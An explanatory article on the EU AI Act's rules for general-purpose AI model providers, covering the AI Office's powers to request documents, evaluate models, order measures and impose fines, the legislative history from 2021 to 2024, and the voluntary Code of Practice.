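# The EU AI Office's powers to demand documents and model access from general-purpose AI providers

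## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose AI providers, and who enforces it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that a few companies develop and many others build into products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand documents from the developers of these models, test the models, and fine developers that don't comply. It does this through its AI Office. What the office can check depends on which obligations the Act places on which developers.

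The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that postponed some rules and rewrote others. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the whole Act that shows the wording now in force.

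International verification means gathering evidence on whether parties to an international agreement are keeping it. For an agreement on AI, much of that evidence would be held by the companies that train the models, which must already provide records to the EU under Chapter V.

### Models and their providers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion became contentious in late 2026.

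The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model includes no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. A model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the network. A model that only transcribes speech does not count even at 10^24 operations, while a model trained with less computation than the threshold does count if it turns out to be general. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its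 enforcement on them.

The provider is the person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. This includes offering the model as a download or through an API, an interface through which outside software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company also places a model on the market if it runs the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This is a broad reading of "supply", and it matters because most of the duties depend on the model being placed on the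 market.

Businesses that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. The Commission sets the threshold at a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and a business that crosses it only has to document its own changes.

### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's online summary of the guidelines includes loss of control over the model among these risks.

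A model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model, is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission must update this threshold when technology makes it out of date. It also treats "most advanced" as a level that changes over time, so a model that qualifies one year may not some years later.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power long before they use it, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. The Commission can therefore know of a large training run while it is still under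 way.

A provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards will not work, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still has the risk they are meant to reduce.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the factors it must weigh, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only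 with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### The duties

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, ready for the AI Office and national authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
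- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes honouring the refusals of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation matters most for what follows because it is the file the AI Office can ask to see. The provider prepares and keeps it, and Article 53 does not require the provider to send it in unless asked.

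Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must state the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must describe how it trained the model, including the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". It must also describe the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, how it obtained and filtered them, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It must report the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and later adjustments such as alignment and fine-tuning.

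All of this applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves providers room to argue about how much detail is required. Downstream businesses still receive much less, because Annex XII, which sets out what providers must give them, does not cover computation, energy or the reasons for design choices.

Article 55 places four more duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, expressly including risks from the model's development as well as its release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's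 life, which it considers to start with the main training run.

The reporting duty fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which suits a product in use better than a model in a laboratory. Article 3(49) defines the term as a malfunction or incident of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

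Open-source developers are exempt from some of these obligations if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its weights (the numbers learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. The Commission adds that they must not monetise the model. The exemptions do not apply to models found to pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
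|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream businesses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

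A provider that follows a European harmonised standard, once one exists, gets a legal presumption of conformity. Following a code of practice, such as the July 2025 code, helps a provider show that it complies but does not create that presumption, as the European Union stated in the preamble to the omnibus. A provider that does neither must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

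### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", so an American or Chinese company has the same duties as a French one.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing its model on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of that documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model reaches the market. On reasoned request, it must give the AI Office whatever the Office needs to establish compliance. The AI Office may deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider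 is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

So a written account of every such model should exist in the EU. Annex XI requires it to give the number of parameters but not their values, and the representative has no duty to hold the model or any means of running it.

The Act also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security.

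### Who supervises

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which contains the rules for general-purpose models, and obliges it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3(47) describes the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and any mention of it in the Act legally means the Commission. The body that investigates a provider therefore belongs to the same institution that conducts EU trade policy and proposes EU laws. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the Office has sufficient powers, and a report due a year later must consider whether the EU needs a dedicated agency.

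Each member state has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board). The Board advises the Commission on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and gives opinions on the scientific panel's alerts. It cannot order or block an investigation, but the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. The AI Office also runs the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

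National authorities mostly supervise AI systems. Each member state has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on its territory. These authorities have no direct power over model providers, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can apply to the AI Office, which must supply any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

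The omnibus expanded the Commission's supervisory role. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, made the underlying model. These include many of the best-known chatbots. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise certain sensitive cases, including some systems from law enforcement bodies and financial institutions.

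### When the duties apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until its powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Throughout the first year of enforcement, the AI Office therefore has full authority over newer models but less authority over these older ones.

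It is hard to tell which models count as new. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as a single model, so a 2026 refinement of a model that reached the market in early 2025 would seem to keep the later deadline. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to write down their reasons.

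## 2021 to 2024: how the powers became law

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It followed EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a finished product is responsible for its safety. It focused on high-risk uses, which the Commission expected to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Suppliers of pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the authorities and with the companies that built products on them. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after negotiators agreed on the Act, the Commission had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that product makers would get the information they needed from their suppliers.

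Member states negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union, whose presidency passes to another government every six months. The Council's position on general-purpose AI shifted with the presidency. Slovenia's text excluded it, and France's then added a new title that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. Under the Czech presidency, the Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That position kept the French approach but left the details to an implementing act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states. This postponed an argument on which governments increasingly disagreed. Developers could also escape the duties simply by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

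The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, the term then used for large models that others build into products. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. Parliament also wanted an AI Office, with a different role from today's. Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), describes an independent EU body in Brussels that would advise authorities, mediate between them and coordinate joint investigations. The summary lists no power to investigate a developer directly.

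### The argument of November 2023

Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated over the two positions in closed talks called the trilogue. On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the decisive session, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a short technical description of its model. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a penalty system after an observation period and an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models.

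Their main argument was that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology," Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters in remarks reprinted by the technology news site The Decoder. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology industry association, supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. It warned that a company of 50 people could pay well over €300,000 in compliance costs to put a single AI product on the market. That estimate was for products, so it is of little use for judging the cost of regulating the few companies that train the largest models.

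Parliament's negotiators wanted the duties in the law itself. Brando Benifei, one of the two members in charge of the file, had said on 15 November that one way to unblock the talks was to take foundation models out of the text and leave them to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He added that delegating was "not the desired scenario", as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

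France, Germany and Italy disagreed with Parliament about whether anyone should be able to compel a developer to comply, not about whether Brussels or national regulators should enforce the rules. They proposed a governance body that could check model cards, and did not ask for national authorities to do it. The contents they suggested for the cards (number of parameters, intended use, limitations, bias studies and adversarial testing) overlap a good deal with the technical documentation that Annex XI now requires.

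Spain, which held the Council presidency, made the case for a central enforcer in a note to member states' ambassadors dated 28 November 2023 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). It argued that national authorities could go on supervising AI systems but that rules for models needed "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". It proposed putting the AI Office inside the Commission, saying this would make the best use of resources. It also expected the Office to become an international reference point, as the first body in the world able to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

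Seven draft articles came with the note, and they correspond closely to what are now Articles 88 to 93 and Article 101. They were not identical. Between November 2023 and the final text, lawmakers mostly made the powers stronger:

| Point | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Computation at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
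| Access for an evaluation | APIs or other means "enabling remote access" | APIs or further means, "including source code" |
| Withdrawing a model from the market | A form of risk mitigation, available after an evaluation | A separate power |
| Who may complain about a model provider | Businesses with a contract with the provider | Any business that builds a system on a model |
| Maximum fine | "[X]%" of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
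| Procedural rights | A hearing before a fine | A hearing before a fine, plus rights taken from product law |

The negotiators reached a political agreement shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and that the codes Paris, Berlin and Rome wanted survived only as a way for developers to meet binding duties. Parliament did get binding duties, but the presidency got its way on the enforcer, and the AI Office became part of the Commission rather than the independent body Parliament had voted for. Negotiators also chose the computing threshold late, after considering figures from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which predicted that any such figure would become less useful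 as smaller models improved.

According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but thought that complex questions remained about whether the EU could enforce it. The answer depends largely on the exact wording of the powers.

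### Who can set the Commission in motion

The omnibus of July 2026 did not change the core of these powers. The Commission's online consolidated text marks every passage the omnibus changed, and it has no such marks in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

Article 88 reserves enforcement against model providers to the Commission because, according to Recital 162, expertise is already concentrated at EU level. A national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to act only where that is "necessary and proportionate" to the authority's own work (wording as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal). The authority therefore needs a case of its own, such as one about a recruitment tool whose faults seem to come from the underlying model.

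Article 89 puts the AI Office in charge of monitoring providers, including whether they follow a code of practice they have signed. It also gives downstream providers, which build AI systems on another company's model, a right to complain. A complaint must name the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the relevant provisions and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission opened a channel for such complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before its powers took effect. The channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Downstream providers are well placed to notice problems because they work with the model every day and receive documentation on it, but they may depend on the provider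 they would be accusing. Article 89 does not oblige the Commission to act on a complaint or set a deadline for replying.

Ordinary people have no such right against a model provider. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, suggests that they could instead complain to a market surveillance authority, which could then ask the Commission to step in. Article 85 lets anyone complain to such an authority about a breach of the Act. The institute notes that the Commission and the courts have yet to confirm this reading.

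### Qualified alerts

The most formal trigger belongs to the scientific panel, which has 60 members. Under Article 90 in the European Commission's text, the panel may send the Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, whether or not the Commission has classified it that way.

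An alert must give reasons, name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and add anything else the panel considers relevant, which may include information the panel gathered itself. Under a Commission regulation of March 2025, at least a simple majority of the panel's members must back an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60 (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The regulation's preamble justifies this rule by the consequences an alert may have for a provider.

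Once an alert arrives, the Commission informs the AI Board and "may" use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. The Future of Life Institute reports that the 2025 regulation gives the Office two weeks to decide. The Commission can also request documents or evaluate a model without an alert. The alert matters most as a check on inaction, since refusing to follow up would mean setting aside the reasoned majority view of the Commission's own experts. However, the Act does not require the Commission to publish the alert or its answer, so outsiders might never learn that the panel had raised one.

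The two grounds also have different consequences. Suspicion that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions can lead to its designation, which brings the extra duties of Article 55. Suspicion of a concrete risk can prompt an evaluation, but the Commission can evaluate a model for the risk it poses only if it is a model with systemic risk. If a smaller model alarmed the panel, the Commission would have to designate it before evaluating that risk, or else examine whether its provider had complied with the ordinary duties.

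### Requests for documents and information

Article 91 is the power the European Commission is likely to use most. It allows the Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

Under that rule, the Commission can request the documentation a provider should already have without showing that it needs it. It can request other information, such as an answer to a question or the records behind a test result, only if that information is necessary to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach before making either kind of request, so it can send them as routine supervision. But both kinds relate to the provider's legal duties, so the Commission could not use paragraph 1 simply to survey the industry or learn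 about a competitor's technology.

The scientific panel opens a second, slightly wider door. If it makes a "duly substantiated request", the Commission may ask a provider for information that the panel needs for its own tasks, provided the request is also proportionate. Those tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating models and advising on which ones pose systemic risk. Information useful for designing a test might be available this way even if it had no bearing on whether a particular provider had complied. The panel cannot write to the provider itself, and the Commission may turn it down. (The article refers for the panel's tasks to Article 68(2), which actually sets the criteria for choosing its members. The tasks are in the next paragraph.)

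Every request must contain:

- the legal basis and the purpose;
- a description of the information required;
- a deadline;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline for answering a request. Before sending one, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, a formal exchange with the provider. The provider or its EU representative must supply the requested information. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The distinction between binding and non-binding requests came with the Digital Omnibus in July 2026 and is not in Article 91.

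### Evaluations

A provider's file gives the provider's own account of the model. The European Commission's text of Article 92 lets the AI Office check that account by testing the model if either of two grounds applies.

The first ground for an evaluation is compliance. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to find out whether the provider has met its duties, but only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", so it has to ask for information first. The Act does not define "insufficient". The word most naturally covers refusals, partial answers, and complete, honest answers that still leave the question open, for instance because the provider's own tests were weak. A provider that wanted to avoid an evaluation would have an incentive to answer fully.

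The second ground is systemic risk at EU level. It applies only to models in the systemic-risk category, and the Office does not have to request information beforehand. The article adds "in particular following a qualified alert", so an alert is the expected occasion but not a condition. The Office need not allege that the provider did anything wrong, because a model could pose a serious risk even if its developer had completed all the required documentation.

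Whichever ground it uses, the Office must first consult the AI Board. The Commission may appoint outside experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. They must have the expertise the Act requires of panel members and be independent of any AI provider. The independence requirement excludes many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, because they work for the companies that build them. There are very few qualified independent evaluators, Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare.

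To test a model, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API would let an evaluator use the model much as a paying customer does. With the source code, the human-readable program that trains or runs the model, an evaluator could see how the developer filters outputs or whether a safeguard described in the documentation exists. The presidency's draft of November 2023 had allowed only means "enabling remote access" and did not mention code, so adding source code extended the Commission's powers.

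The article does not mention model weights. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's cooperation and alter it, which APIs normally don't allow. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough that whether it covers weights is open to argument. The Commission set out detailed access rules only in July 2026, in an implementing act published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

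A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Article 91 does not require reasons, so the Commission has to justify a test more fully than a request for documents or information. The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue first, covering the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other precautions. This can be an easy way for the Office to find out which tests are worth running. The 2024 text of Articles 91 to 93 does not let officials enter a company's premises.

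### Measures and binding commitments

Under the European Commission's text of Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do three things:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all providers and the rule on EU representatives;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
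- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider failed to assess the risks of its most capable model, the Commission could not use this item to require the assessment. It could fine the provider for the breach, or evaluate the model and request risk reduction if the results were worrying enough. The gap may come from the November draft, which had a bracketed placeholder matching the heading of the chapter on every provider's duties. The duties for systemic risk were in a separate chapter.

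The third item became broader after November. The draft listed withdrawal as an example of risk mitigation, which the Commission could demand only after an evaluation had raised serious concern. The adopted text makes it a separate item without that condition. Read literally, the text allows the Commission to ask a company to withdraw a model from the EU market without evaluating it first, if the Commission can show that this is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it.

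Christoph describes the three powers as escalating from documents to testing to measures, which is a reasonable forecast of how a cautious regulator would behave. The law requires that order in only two cases. The Office must gather information before it evaluates a model for compliance, and it must evaluate a model before it requests risk reduction. Otherwise the Commission may start with any power the facts allow.

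The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before requesting any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue that would reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without any finding that it broke the law. Both sides may prefer this to a long case, because the Commission gets an enforceable promise quickly and the provider avoids a finding against it. But nobody establishes whether the provider had complied, so the outcome is less useful as a guide for other companies.

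### Procedural rights

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, adapted to their situation. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company without delay and inform it of its remedies. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts, unless an urgent risk makes that impossible. The preamble to the AI Act, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's page on *Article 94*, describes these rights as a safeguard that applies "where needed" beyond those in the Act itself.

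The November draft had no equivalent. It gave companies a hearing only before a fine, although a request to withdraw a model could cost them far more.

### Fines

Article 101 provides the penalty behind all of these powers. In the European Commission's text of Article 101, the ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For turnover *T* in euros, the maximum fine is the larger of 0.03 × *T* and 15,000,000. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for larger companies and the fixed sum for smaller ones:

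| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

The maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small providers. For a company with €200 million in annual turnover, it is 7.5%. The Commission must set the actual fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep it proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

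The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, has:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a requested measure;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute argues that "the relevant provisions" probably include the main duties in Articles 53 and 55 and also procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a very large model or appointing an EU representative. Under that reading, the Commission could fine a company for never announcing its training run, even if the company could show that the model was safe.

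Christoph's article gives a lower ceiling on fines, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore a request for information or deny access for an evaluation. The text of Article 101 does not support this, because its opening sentence sets one ceiling for all four grounds listed under it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €200 million on Christoph's reading and €600 million under the text of Article 101.

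The lower figure comes from Article 99(5), which sets fines for companies that give false or misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the American law firm Steptoe, shows the two rules side by side. The confusion is understandable because Agence Europe's account of the December 2023 agreement also mentioned a smaller penalty for inaccurate information, then set at €7.5 million or 1.5%.

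Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for obstruction as for other breaches, so refusing to answer can bring as large a fine as the breach it conceals. If the maximum for obstruction were lower, a company with something serious to hide might do better to refuse and pay the smaller fine. Article 101 does not explain how the Commission should apply the maximum to a provider that both obstructs it and commits another breach. The article also refers to a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows for as long as a company fails to comply, but the sentence that grants the power to penalise providers mentions only fines.

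The 3% maximum is modest compared with other EU technology laws. The maximum is 6% under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, as Christoph points out. But the Commission imposes fines on model providers itself, while a data protection case usually depends on a single national authority, and critics accuse some of these authorities of moving slowly or lacking staff.

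Before fining a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can then challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can replace the Commission's figure with its own, which may be higher.

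## August 2025 to July 2026: duties without compulsory powers

For twelve months after the duties in Chapter V began to apply in August 2025, the AI Office could not force a provider to answer a question, give access to a model for testing or pay a fine. Officials had to rely on what providers chose to tell them and what many had promised to supply under a voluntary code.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, wrote in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and access to models "will become mandatory" when the powers take effect in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The question followed revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA, the EU's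 cybersecurity agency, access to the model, which the Commission could not have ordered at the time.

### What signatories promised to supply

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that providers can rely on it to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for any provider of a general-purpose model, while the third, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

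Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories draw up documentation for each model and keep it current. A standard Model Documentation Form covers the general part of Annex XI and the information that downstream businesses receive. The common form should help officials compare companies.

The safety and security chapter, also from the European Commission (2025), is a better source of evidence because signatories must submit some of it without being asked. The company first writes a safety and security framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then lists the systemic risks the model might pose, develops scenarios for each, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It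 compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges, by the criteria it set itself, that the risks are acceptable.

Before placing the model on the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Among other things, the report must cover:

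- how the company trained the model, what the model can do and how it tends to behave;
- how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- the principles the company wants the model to follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's message);
- the results of the risk analysis and a detailed justification for accepting the risks;
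- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The conditions are probably the most useful item for a regulator. If a company writes that a model is acceptable because it cannot do a certain task unaided, one good test showing that it can refutes the company's argument. The report's weakness is that the code ties it to a market release, so the Office need not receive one for an unreleased model.

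After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the model. This covers the most capable version on the market, the one with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Evaluators may work through an API, on the signatory's premises or on hardware it supplies. The signatory may not train its models on their tests without permission, retaliate against them if they follow its rules, or normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

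Evaluators get much more access than ordinary customers, and because they can publish, their findings can reach the AI Office without passing through the provider. But the provider writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it does not have to give them this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model under the code's rules.

The code is stricter than the Act on serious incidents. It requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, where the Act requires one "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives two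 of the deadlines for first reports: two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and let users and third parties report them.

### Who signed and who did not

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, down from 28 in April. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight small organisations were no longer listed and one had been added, and the Commission gives no reason on the page. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but no leading developer has done so. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

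xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign any of the code and was, as Christoph noted, the most prominent major provider to refuse. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list of signatories either, so the code brought in almost no information about the strongest Chinese models.

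For signatories, the European Commission promised to focus on whether they were following the code. Those that did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing would get the benefit of the doubt, because the code was new and some measures, such as cybersecurity, take time. A provider that did not sign would have to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they met the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the code. It could also expect more requests for information and model access throughout the model's life, since the Office would know less about it.

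This gave companies a reason to sign, but a weak one during the first year, when nobody had to answer the Office's requests, however many it sent. It also meant that the Office knew least about the companies that had made the fewest commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the benefit of signing when it described it as bringing a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard brings.

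### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office questioned providers mainly through technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges about how a company meets its duties. Before the Office's compulsory powers took effect, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* called these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Office said it had received information and held dialogues since August 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. It planned to keep its formal powers for cases where dialogue was not sufficient.

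Informal talks let officials put follow-up questions to the engineers who ran a test, and let a company admit a weakness without starting a case against itself. But in that first year the Commission could not fine anyone for a misleading answer.

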